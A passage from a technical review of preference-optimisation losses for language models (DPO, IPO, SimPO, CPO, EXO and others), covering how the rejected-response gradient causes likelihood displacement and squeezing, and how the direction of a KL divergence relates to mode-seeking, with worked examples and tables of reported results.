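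If the harm comes from pushing down tokens that are already unlikely, the simplest remedy is to push them less. The unlikelihood loss already does this, because its coefficient is p / (1 − p). For D, that is about 0.05, so the step would be roughly a nineteenth as large as in the example. DPO does not do this at the start of training. Its weight depends on how far the policy has widened the gap between the two responses relative to the reference policy. At the first step the gap has not changed for any pair, so every pair gets the same weight, however improbable its rejected response.

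Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, studied the problem in models that handle both images and text. They call a rejected response that the model already considers very unlikely an "easy negative". DPO's weight does shrink as the gap widens, but they argue that it shrinks too slowly. When the model already separates a pair with 80% to 99% confidence, between 20% and 1% of the maximum push remains. They therefore multiply the rejected response's term by a "cooling weight":

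w = σ((average log-probability per token − floor) / τ)

The weight is one half when the average equals the chosen floor and approaches zero for much less likely responses. The parameter τ sets how sharply the weight changes. One limitation is that an average can hide a single very unlikely token among many likely ones, and that token would still receive almost the full push.

Zhang and colleagues also add a preliminary stage, which they say keeps rejected responses from becoming too unlikely. As written, however, its penalty applies when those responses become too likely, so it is unclear why the stage should help. The full method also relies mainly on negatives sampled from the current policy. The table below compares the full method with standard ones on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. CIDEr scores a caption by its similarity to human-written ones, and the other two columns give accuracy on general tests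 of image understanding.

| Training | COCO captions (CIDEr) | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 136.5 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| DPO with cooling and the other changes | 142.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |

Ordinary DPO did no better than supervised fine-tuning on the two accuracy tests. The table doesn't separate the effects of the changes, but Zhang and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that the cooling weight was the main source of the gains.

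Two other papers tried similar remedies. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the downward push only once a rejected response has become very unlikely, on the grounds that many other rejected responses are still informative. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also found that weakening the push markedly reduced squeezing.

Easy negatives don't always hurt performance. In experiments on medical exam questions, *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) used randomly chosen wrong options as the rejected responses. DPO scored 8 points below supervised fine-tuning with Phi-3-mini and 14 points below with Qwen2.5-7B, but 7 points above it with Llama-3.2-3B. The paper's explanation is that a model already strong in the subject learns little from a random wrong answer, while a weaker model learns more. The results fit the squeezing account,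 but they cover only three models, and weak negatives could lower scores simply by being uninformative.

### From one step to a whole run

The effect of a push can reverse as training continues. Pushing down A once flattens the four-response distribution. If training keeps pushing down A with the same learning rate, the probabilities change like this:

| Steps | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
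| 0 | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 45% | 36% | 12% | 6% |
| 2 | 27% | 53% | 14% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 93% | 4% | 2% |

By the fifth step, A has become an unlikely response, and the distribution is more peaked than it was at the start, with its peak at B. The loss doesn't measure whether B is any good. Training on a fixed dataset can keep pushing A down, but a policy that generates its own negatives would rarely produce A by then.

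The formula for one update also leaves out effects that grow with the square of the learning rate, and it extends to a whole run only if the similarities between examples stay fairly stable. Ren and Sutherland checked that assumption in their own experiments, but they do not apply the analysis directly to PPO, which assigns credit token by token. The analysis also does not show how positive and negative updates interact over thousands of steps. Wang and colleagues measured the two kinds of update separately at checkpoints throughout training. They found that the role of the negative updates changed during DPO, and that in PPO and GRPO the negative updates did not steadily push the model towards its final answers.

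## The rejected-response term in DPO and related losses

Each DPO update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. But the loss can decrease without the preferred response becoming more likely, and in many runs that response becomes less likely.

### The DPO gradient

For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, let

g = log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

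This is how much training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities. It starts at zero, and the DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(βg). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the reference probabilities are constants, so the chain rule gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived:

gradient of loss = −β σ(−βg) × [gradient of log π(y⁺ | x) − gradient of log π(y⁻ | x)]

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so the first term in the brackets raises the probability of the preferred response, as supervised fine-tuning would. The second term is the negative gradient, which lowers the probability of the rejected response. Both terms have the weight β σ(−βg), which is β/2 at the start and shrinks as the gap widens. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 54% of its initial value when g reaches 10, and to under 10% when g reaches 30. If the gap becomes smaller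 than it was under the reference policy, the weight grows towards β.

Without this weight, DPO would amount to supervised fine-tuning plus gradient ascent on the rejected response. *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Xu et al., 2025) notes that this combination makes a model collapse quickly.

The weight works poorly for pairs of nearly identical responses, which are common in mathematics. Mao and colleagues give the example of two solutions that differ in one digit, where the policy gives the right digit a probability of 80% and the wrong one 5%. If the reference policy considered the two digits equally likely, g is only 2.8, and the weight is still 86% of its initial value. For the weight to fall below 10% of its initial value, the right digit would have to become about six trillion times as likely as the wrong one. Two long responses with little in common can reach the same total gap through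 small shifts at many tokens.

### IPO's fixed margin and SimPO's missing reference

DPO's weight never reaches zero, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. Most datasets label each pair once, which makes the preferred response look as if it would win every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no finite difference in reward gives a 100% chance of winning. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes IPO as a response to this weakness, which can leave a DPO policy nearly deterministic. IPO's loss is

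(g − 1/(2τ))²

where τ sets the strength of the regularisation. The shared weight becomes 2 × (1/(2τ) − g). With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The weight shrinks steadily to zero at that point and then changes sign, so if a pair overshoots, IPO lowers the preferred response and raises the rejected one.

IPO's target gap is relative to the reference policy, so training can reach it and still leave a pair in the wrong order, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. If the reference policy's log-probability is 8 higher for the rejected response, reaching a target gap of 5 still leaves that response's log-probability 3 higher, which makes it about 20 times as likely as the preferred one.

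*SimPO* (2024) removes the reference policy. Its loss uses each response's average log-probability per token, written a⁺ and a⁻ here, and adds a margin γ:

−log σ(β a⁺ − β a⁻ − γ)

SimPO's weight therefore depends on how the policy ranks the pair now, not on how much the ranking has changed. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the sigmoid part of the weight starts at 73% of its maximum if the two averages are equal, and at 5% if the rejected response's average is 2 lower. DPO would give both pairs the same initial weight. The drawback is that SimPO's loss doesn't tie the policy to its starting point. Mao and colleagues compared four methods and found that SimPO moved the log-probabilities of the trained model's answers furthest from the starting model's.

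### How both probabilities can fall

Consider a pair whose two responses were equally likely under the reference policy, with β = 0.1:

| | log π(y⁺) | log π(y⁻) | g | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −50 | −50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | −45 | −55 | 10 | 0.31 |
| Policy B | −60 | −70 | 10 | 0.31 |

Policies A and B have the same DPO loss and the same IPO loss, although policy B makes the preferred response about 22,000 times less likely than it was at the start. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both losses control the ratio of the preferred and rejected responses' probabilities, but not how far each probability moves from its value under the reference policy.

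Training can end at policy B even though the gradient contains a term that raises the preferred response, because both terms change the same parameters. Let G⁺ and G⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, c the shared weight and η the learning rate. For a small step of gradient descent on this pair,

change in log π(y⁺) ≈ ηc × [‖G⁺‖² − G⁺·G⁻]

The preferred response loses probability when G⁻ is large enough and points in a similar direction to G⁺, though its gap over the rejected response still widens by about ηc‖G⁺ − G⁻‖². Tajwar and colleagues proved that if G⁺·G⁻ is zero or negative on average throughout training, adding the negative gradient leaves the preferred responses at least as likely as positive-only training would.

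### Measurements during training

Tajwar and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses in held-out pairs. DPO lowered both with Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions and responses. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, it raised the log-probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised both log-probabilities in each setting, and the gap between them ended near zero.

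Their explanation is that UltraFeedback's pairs are easier to tell apart, since a GPT-4 response may be paired with a GPT-3.5 one, and that the larger model has enough capacity to change the two responses' probabilities separately. The two runs differ in model, dataset and starting point, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered. When Tajwar and colleagues changed only the number of prompts in a small artificial problem, IPO raised the probability of the preferred responses with few prompts and lowered it with many.

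Tang and colleagues trained 770-million-parameter models with IPO and measured the probability of the preferred responses in the original dataset. It fell in every run, online and offline, and most sharply in the offline runs. In online training, this drop can be harmless, because the policy trains on its own newer responses, which may be better. That explanation doesn't apply to offline training, which has no newer responses but still improved the policy.

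Later work finds the same pattern in other models. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses can fall with Pythia-410M. *ACPO* (2026) studies models that handle images and text. Under DPO, the preferred response's implicit reward (β times its log-ratio to the reference policy) rose briefly and then declined, ending at about +2, compared with −25 for the rejected response. *ACPO* calls this likelihood displacement, but the positive final value means the preferred response was still more likely than at the start.

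Some decline can also be unavoidable. If supervised fine-tuning has made the reference policy match the distribution of preferred responses exactly, the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses is −KL(π_ref || π). This is never positive, so any change to the policy lowers their average log-probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* cites an argument of this kind to conclude that DPO inevitably lowers the log-probability of preferred responses. Tajwar and colleagues reply that real training rarely meets this condition, because both responses usually come from the reference policy and a finite model may not match the data exactly.

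### Displacement from similar pairs

Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier work attributed the fall in the preferred response's probability to long responses, large datasets, limited model capacity or the initial fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues tested whether these factors were necessary by training models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree with it. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

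| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |

The displacement was benign in the first case because the answer kept its meaning. In the other two, the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing, and some of the probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. This also happened without initial fine-tuning, and with IPO.

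A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, by a list of numbers for that token. Suppose each list has only one number, which is 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. If it moves by one unit, the logit of "No" falls by 1, that of "Never" falls by 2, and that of "Yes" rises by 1. "No" has risen relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained the most. This example leaves out changes to the tokens' own numbers, which would raise the logit of "No".

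In the earlier softmax example, each response had its own logit, and equal pushes cancelled for every response other than the chosen and rejected ones. Here the logits share a hidden state, so displacement can occur even at the first token, where both responses have the same preceding text.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states over the preferred response and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one:

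CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The derivation treats the hidden states as freely adjustable and replaces a set of coefficients with 1 because most of them are positive in practice.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm by it and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always had more displacement, and the preferred responses in the lowest-scoring groups became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement. However, the score partly reflects length, since pairs with longer rejected responses tend to score higher.

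### A safety failure and the proposed filter

Razin and colleagues next used DPO to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled whether each was a refusal. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties. The models already refused often, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

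The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, but probability also moved from refusals to harmful answers. The models had written the paired responses themselves just before training, so starting with on-policy pairs didn't prevent the failure.

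To filter out pairs with similar responses, Razin and colleagues adjusted the CHES score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. This prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Filtering this heavily is practical for an aim as narrow as refusal, but it may discard too much data in general preference training.

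### The 3D-properties analysis

*3D-Properties* (2025) describes three stages of decline under DPO. The probability of the rejected response drops drastically, training then degrades into suppressing that response without guiding the model toward the preferred one, and probability disperses to responses outside the dataset. Yan, Miao and colleagues derive these stages from the loss's derivatives with respect to the probabilities of the two responses. The derivative for the rejected response is π(y⁺)/π(y⁻) times as large as the one for the preferred response, so it dominates as the rejected response becomes less likely.

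This derivation overstates the imbalance. Training changes the parameters, and a given change in a response's log-probability changes its probability in proportion to how likely it already is. Applying the chain rule therefore cancels the ratio and gives both terms equal weight, as in the DPO gradient above. A milder imbalance remains because the gradient on a token's own logit is larger when the token is unlikely.

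The experiments don't depend on that derivation. Yan and colleagues trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it to two responses that never appeared in the data. The decline was mildest when both the preferred and the rejected responses started out likely, as they would if the policy had generated them.

They then ran DPO on mathematics problems with Baichuan2 models, taking each response in a pair either from the model itself or from elsewhere. Before DPO, a GPT-4 grader gave the 13-billion-parameter model full marks on 32.2% of the test problems. After DPO, this rose to 37.1% when the model had written both responses and 32.9% when it had written only the rejected one, but fell to 28.3% when it had written only the preferred one and 26.8% when it had written neither. The rejected responses also lost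 probability most slowly when the model had written both. The 33-billion-parameter model also did best with pairs it had written, at 47.5%, but did almost as well when it had written neither response, at 46.6%.

Yan and colleagues also tried Flex-DPO, which gives the two responses separate values of β so that developers can weaken the push on the rejected one. It beat ordinary DPO on the mathematics problems. In a poem-writing test with the preferred response's β fixed at 0.1, lowering the rejected response's β below about 0.08 no longer helped consistently. They suggest that too weak a push makes DPO behave like supervised fine-tuning and generalise less well. The rejected term therefore seems useful as well as harmful.

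### Anchoring the preferred response

DPO-Positive, introduced by Pal and colleagues in 2024, leaves the rejected term in place and subtracts a penalty from g:

λ × max(0, log [π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁺ | x)])

The penalty is zero unless the preferred response is less likely under the trained policy than under the reference policy. In the numerical example, policy A has no penalty. With λ = 1, policy B's penalty of 10 cancels its whole gap, so its loss returns to 0.69.

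A more common remedy, used in methods such as CPO (contrastive preference optimization), adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, −log π(y⁺ | x), to the contrastive loss. Unlike DPO-Positive's penalty, this term continues to push the preferred response's probability up after it has returned to its original value.

Mao and colleagues instead changed how the push on rejected tokens fades. Their bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss treats each response separately and needs no pairs. If a rejected token has probability p now and had p_ref under the reference policy, the push on its logit once p has fallen below p_ref is proportional to

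p × (1 − p_ref) / p_ref

With BNF, a token that starts at 50% receives a push of 0.5, which falls to 0.05 when its probability reaches 5%. Gradient ascent would apply a push of 0.95 at that point. But BNF still applies a push of almost 1 at first to a token that starts at 0.1%, so it doesn't prevent a strong push on tokens that were unlikely from the beginning.

Mao and colleagues compared these methods on pairs that the starting models generated. The table gives win rates against an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

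| Training | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 78.5% | 18.9% | 42.7% |
| DPO | 62.2% | 70.5% | 30.4% | 42.2% |
| IPO | 51.3% | 79.9% | 26.1% | 35.8% |
| SimPO | 52.5% | 56.6% | 36.6% | 33.7% |
| CPO | 44.9% | 79.2% | 28.3% | 42.3% |
| BNF | 52.1% | 77.0% | 34.5% | 39.7% |

With Llama-3-8B, CPO avoided DPO's loss in arithmetic but scored 17 points lower on Arena-Hard, and BNF fell between them. With Mistral-7B, DPO hardly affected arithmetic, so there was little loss to prevent. Adding a likelihood term doesn't guarantee that arithmetic is preserved. SLiC-HF also uses one, and its Llama-3-8B model fell to 66.6% on GSM8K.

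*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) found a larger drop in performance. DPO with an added likelihood term and Cal-DPO, another remedy for displacement, both scored about half as high as plain DPO on the paper's two measures of alignment. The paper's own method uses difficult pairs for supervised fine-tuning instead of discarding them.

Other papers change the constraint. *ACPO* constrains the preferred and rejected responses differently, and it kept the preferred response's reward stable at about twice the level of an earlier method, DPO-Shift. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence from which DPO's loss is derived.

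### Choosing pairs by gradient utility

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, keep a fixed dataset but choose which pairs to train on as the policy changes. If p is the model's confidence in the correct order, they define a pair's gradient utility as

(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p) + ε)

The numerator measures how much there is to correct. The denominator measures the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its gradient changes. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, the score is 9 when p is 10%, 1 when p is 50% and about 0.1 when p is 90%. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model confidently gets wrong.

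The SAGE method applies this formula to each response separately and divides the result by the response's length. A rejected response scores highly if it has become more likely than it was under the reference policy, so SAGE tends to lower the probability of responses that the policy currently favours. On eight mathematics tests, SAGE raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 55.1 to 59.0, compared with 56.6 for training on all 4,134 pairs. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the averages over five runs were 37.3 with SAGE and 36.1 with all pairs.

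Wu and colleagues used a loss called noise-contrastive alignment, which compares each response with the reference policy separately and so already discourages a drop in the preferred response's probability. Their main results don't include the preferred responses' probabilities, so the gains may be unrelated to displacement. They found that the ranking of pairs by utility changed substantially during training, with a correlation below 0.5 between early and late checkpoints. A filter applied once before training, such as the one based on CHES, could become outdated in the same way.

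### Whether displacement is a fault

A fall in the preferred response's probability does not necessarily mean that training has failed. The preferred response only has to be better than the rejected one, so a policy that learns to write something better than both should give both less probability. Tang and colleagues' offline policies improved while the preferred responses became less probable, and DPO had the highest Arena-Hard score with Llama-3-8B. Razin and colleagues accept that this displacement is probably often benign in general instruction-following.

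Anchored methods score lower, which suggests but doesn't prove that some displacement helps. The added likelihood term also pulls the policy towards imitating the dataset, which could limit improvement even if displacement were harmless. A clearer test would keep the strength of that pull constant and check which responses gained probability.

Displacement is more dangerous when few alternatives are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) connects DPO's poor results in mathematics to the small number of correct responses to each problem. A request for advice may have many good replies, but most alternatives to a correct proof are wrong, and the main alternative to refusing a harmful request is complying with it.

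For the negative-gradient hypothesis, this means DPO can improve a policy without making the preferred responses more likely. Tajwar and colleagues therefore describe DPO as extrapolating from its data, which may have good or bad results.

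## Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

The other half of the hypothesis is that the successful methods are mode-seeking. A mode is a peak of a distribution, here a high-probability response or group of similar responses. Tajwar and colleagues connect mode-seeking to the direction of a KL divergence.

### Two directions of one divergence

Let q be the target policy and p the policy in training. Then

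forward KL = KL(q || p) = sum over responses of q × log(q / p)

reverse KL = KL(p || q) = sum over responses of p × log(p / q)

Forward KL weights errors by the target's probabilities, so its penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving a response that is likely under the target approaches zero. Reverse KL weights errors by the policy's own probabilities, so the penalty is small when the policy ignores a good response and large when it produces one the target almost rules out.

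The textbook illustration fits one bell curve to a target with two equal humps. Put the humps at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and compare two candidate curves:

| Fitted curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, centred between the humps | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow, on one hump | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Forward KL strongly favours the wide curve, which covers both humps but peaks between them, at zero, where its density is nearly 30 times the target's. Reverse KL favours the narrow curve, which misses half of the target but rarely produces samples that are unlikely under the target. If the humps are two kinds of good answer and the space between them is nonsense, the narrow curve is the better policy.

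This contrast arises because one bell curve cannot match two humps. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a sufficiently flexible policy can match the target under either divergence. Even a little flexibility can change the result. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) started a single-curve policy on one hump and trained it towards another. Forward KL preserved more of the overlap with the old hump, as the textbook picture suggests, but when the policy had two curves, reverse KL preserved more.

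Language models are far more flexible than a bell curve, but they may still be unable to match the target policy. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu et al., 2024) cites a proof that models which write one token at a time cannot represent every distribution of the target policy's form. It also notes that judging a complete response, as a reward model does, is a less constrained task than generating one. It is unclear how much this limits real preference training.

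### The difference partway through training

Tajwar and colleagues make a different argument, about the route that training takes, which applies even if the policy can match the target exactly. Suppose each response has its own logit. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then changes the logits by

forward KL: η (q − p)

reverse KL: η p [log(q / p) + KL(p || q)]

The forward update depends only on the difference between a response's probability and its target. In the reverse update, the bracket is log(q/p) minus its average over the policy's own samples, which is −KL(p || q). This is the REINFORCE update with log(q/p) as the reward and the average reward as the baseline. The factor p appears because the policy samples likely responses more often.

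Take two good responses, A and B, and a bad one, C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target q | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Policy p | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Logit change, forward KL (η = 1) | +0.15 | +0.40 | −0.55 |
| Logit change, reverse KL (η = 1) | +0.42 | +0.16 | −0.58 |

Both updates push C down by a similar amount. Forward KL gives the larger boost to B, which is further below its target. Reverse KL backs A, the good response that is already likelier. Repeating the updates shows what this does over a longer run:

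| Steps | Forward KL: A, B, C | Reverse KL: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30%, 5%, 65% | 30%, 5%, 65% |
| 1 | 44%, 9%, 47% | 52%, 7%, 42% |
| 3 | 50%, 21%, 29% | 66%, 9%, 24% |
| 5 | 46%, 32%, 21% | 64%, 15%, 21% |
| 10 | 44%, 43%, 14% | 48%, 37%, 15% |

Under reverse KL, A rises well past its target before B catches up. Stopping after three steps would therefore give a more concentrated policy, with a good answer 76% of the time compared with 71% under forward KL. By the fifth step this advantage is gone. The size of the advantage also depends on using the same learning rate for both objectives, since a higher rate would speed up forward KL too.

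Tajwar and colleagues generalise this pattern in a theorem (their Theorem 6.5) that compares two responses after one step. It has three cases:

- **Equal current probabilities, different targets.** Reverse KL separates the two responses faster, but only if their current probability is above a value that lies between the two targets. If both have a probability of 40% and their targets are 40% and 10%, reverse KL moves their logits apart by 0.55 and forward KL by 0.30. If both start at 5%, the figures are 0.07 and 0.30.
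- **Equal targets well above both current probabilities.** Reverse KL favours the likelier response and forward KL the rarer one, as with A and B. The theorem's heading for this case is that reverse KL raises only a subset of such responses, which is too strong, because B gains probability as well.
- **Equal targets well below both current probabilities.** Reverse KL cuts the likelier response more sharply. With targets of 2% and current probabilities of 50% and 20%, its changes are −0.75 and −0.12, compared with −0.48 and −0.18 for forward KL.

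Reverse KL acts strongly on responses the policy already produces and weakly on rare ones, so it is not faster in general. It helps most when some good response is already fairly likely. The theorem also assumes separate logits and exact gradients, and neither assumption holds in real training.

### Which training methods seek modes

The link from reverse KL to reinforcement learning is exact. As in the derivation of DPO, the reward equals β · log(q/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the standard objective gives

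average reward − β · KL(p || π_ref) = −β · KL(p || q) + constant

Maximising the penalised reward therefore minimises reverse KL to the target. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* adds that this holds only if the objective includes the KL penalty, which some reinforcement learning on mathematics and code leaves out.

Tajwar and colleagues' Lemma 6.1 extends the result to positive-only methods that use fresh samples, such as online best-of-N and RAFT. The proof assumes that these methods optimise the same penalised reward, which isn't obvious, but the example supports the broader conclusion. Suppose the policy samples responses, keeps A and B, discards C, and trains only on what it kept. Averaged over samples, each logit changes by p × (reward − average reward), where the reward is 1 for A and B and 0 for C:

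A: +0.195, B: +0.033, C: −0.228

C loses probability even though no sampled response gets a negative coefficient. A's logit gains six times as much as B's because A is sampled six times as often, so the concentration here comes from sampling.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead suggest that RAFT and similar methods approximate a forward KL towards a filtered distribution. In the example, filtering the policy's samples leaves 86% A and 14% B, and a forward KL step towards that distribution is the same as the update above except in size. Both descriptions fit this step because they use different targets. The filtered distribution changes whenever the policy does, and A's lead can grow with each new batch. If training instead matched each filtered batch exactly before sampling again, the ratio of A to B would stay at six to one.

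Positive-only training on a fixed dataset has a fixed target. Lemma 6.3 shows that these methods minimise forward KL to the reference policy's distribution after reweighting each response by how much the method rewards it. The term "mode-covering" can be misleading here, since the policy learns to reproduce the proportions in the data rather than to give good answers equal shares. If the starting policy supplied the data in the example, training would end at 86% A and 14% B.

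Offline contrastive methods such as DPO and IPO need a separate argument, because they do not optimise reverse KL. Lemma 6.2 compares the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses with and without the negative term. For one small step, that term adds

η c (‖G⁻‖² − G⁺·G⁻)

to the gap, where c is its coefficient and G⁺ and G⁻ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The term can therefore narrow the gap if G⁺ is much larger than G⁻ and points in a similar direction. The proof shows that this can't happen for every possible rejected response. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the gradient of log-probability is zero, so G⁺·G⁻ averages zero while ‖G⁻‖² averages more than zero. At least one rejected response must make the negative term useful.

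The lemma guarantees only that a suitable dataset exists, not that developers have one. It is stated for every training step, but its proof uses the same gradients for both runs, which is exact only for the first step. More importantly, widening the gap between two responses is not the same as concentrating probability on a few good ones. To explain that concentration, Tajwar and colleagues rely on the squeezing effect, which favors modes of the current policy, whereas reverse KL favors modes of the target. In the example, the current policy's mode is C, the bad response.

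The classification can be laid out by the source of the responses and the sign of the updates:

| | Fresh samples | Fixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Raises some responses and lowers others | PPO, REINFORCE: mode-seeking through reverse KL | DPO, IPO: mode-seeking through squeezing |
| Only raises responses | Online best-of-N, RAFT: mode-seeking through repeated sampling | Offline best-of-N: mode-covering through forward KL |

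A method can thus seek modes without a negative gradient, or use a negative gradient with a mode-covering objective. According to *Cal-DPO* (2024), the contrastive part of its loss minimises forward KL "with negative gradients". Earlier work on unlikelihood training had already shown that a negative gradient can make a model's text more varied. So even strong evidence that mode-seeking helps would not show that the gains come from lowering the probability of bad responses.

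### Which divergence DPO minimises

Some papers call DPO a reverse KL method, while others call it a forward KL method. Part of the disagreement is about which two distributions the divergence compares.

DPO and standard reinforcement learning use the same reverse KL penalty, KL(π || π_ref). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO this way and attributes less diverse output to the penalty's mode-seeking nature. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) introduced f-DPO, which derives similar losses from other penalties, including forward KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between forward and reverse KL. Changing the penalty also changes the target policy. In the paper's experiments, reverse KL usually gave the best alignment and the least diversity.

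Ji and colleagues study how the DPO loss compares the trained policy with a given target. They generalise DPO from two responses to K responses sampled from the fine-tuned model. A softmax over the reward model's scores gives a target distribution over the K responses, and the policy's log-ratios to the reference policy give a second distribution. The generalised DPO loss is the cross-entropy between the two, weighted by the target's probabilities, which equals the forward KL plus a constant. They proved that as K approaches infinity, the gradient of this loss becomes that of the forward KL from the full target to the policy.

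The alternative, EXO (efficient exact optimization), swaps the two distributions and so approaches reverse KL. It uses samples from the fixed fine-tuned model and reweights them to account for how the policy has changed. A method can therefore optimize reverse KL without on-policy sampling, although the reweighting becomes unreliable if the policy differs greatly from the fine-tuned model.

The theorem does not directly describe ordinary DPO, which has two responses and a label that treats one as certain to win. For a single pair, DPO and EXO both depend only on g, the change in the gap between the two log-probabilities since the start of training. Their gradients therefore raise the preferred response and lower the rejected one with equal weights, and switching the divergence changes only the size of that shared weight. EXO replaces the hard label with a small probability ε that the rejected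 response should win. With ε at 1%, and leaving out a common factor of β, the weights are:

| βg | DPO | EXO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (policy has moved the wrong way) | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0 |

DPO's gradient is largest on pairs where the policy has moved the wrong way, while EXO's is very small on those pairs and largest where the policy hasn't clearly moved either way. EXO's behavior resembles the three-response example, where reverse KL gave little weight to the good response that the policy rarely produced. Both losses have a negative gradient, so the dispute over KL direction is separate from the question of whether to push down rejected responses.

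Ji and colleagues tested the methods on summarizing Reddit posts with Pythia-2.8B. The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one marked as preferred in the dataset.

| Training | From preference pairs | With a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.5% | 41.0% |
| EXO | 55.0% | 64.0% |
| PPO | | 52.0% |

On a separate task, writing positive film reviews with GPT-2 Large, DPO with a reward model improved on DPO with pairs when K was 4, but got worse when K rose to 8. Ji and colleagues attribute this to forward KL. The summarization results are weaker evidence about the effect of the divergence, because the main comparison used the same hyperparameters, such as β, for EXO and DPO. The two methods weight examples differently throughout training, so the same settings can produce different effective step sizes.

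*Cal-DPO* agrees with Ji and colleagues that the contrastive loss corresponds to forward KL. It adds a calibration term, proves that the combined loss is an upper bound on reverse KL, and says this makes the method mode-seeking, like reinforcement learning. Tajwar and colleagues call DPO mode-seeking without that term. These positions are compatible if *Cal-DPO* uses "mode-seeking" to describe the divergence a loss approximates with unlimited samples, and Tajwar and colleagues use it to describe where probability moves during a finite run. The second sense is closer to the one the hypothesis relies on, and Ren and Sutherland's measurements of sharper predictions during DPO support calling DPO mode-seeking in that sense.

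### Whether the direction decides diversity

If reverse KL makes a policy concentrate, replacing it with forward KL should make the policy's answers more varied. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this often fails because the target itself is concentrated. Under the usual reverse KL penalty, the target's relative preference for two responses is

log [q(y₁) / q(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

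With β at 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward lead of only 0.1 multiplies the better response's probability relative to the other's by more than 10⁴³. A policy that matched this target perfectly would have almost no diversity, whichever divergence it was trained to minimise.

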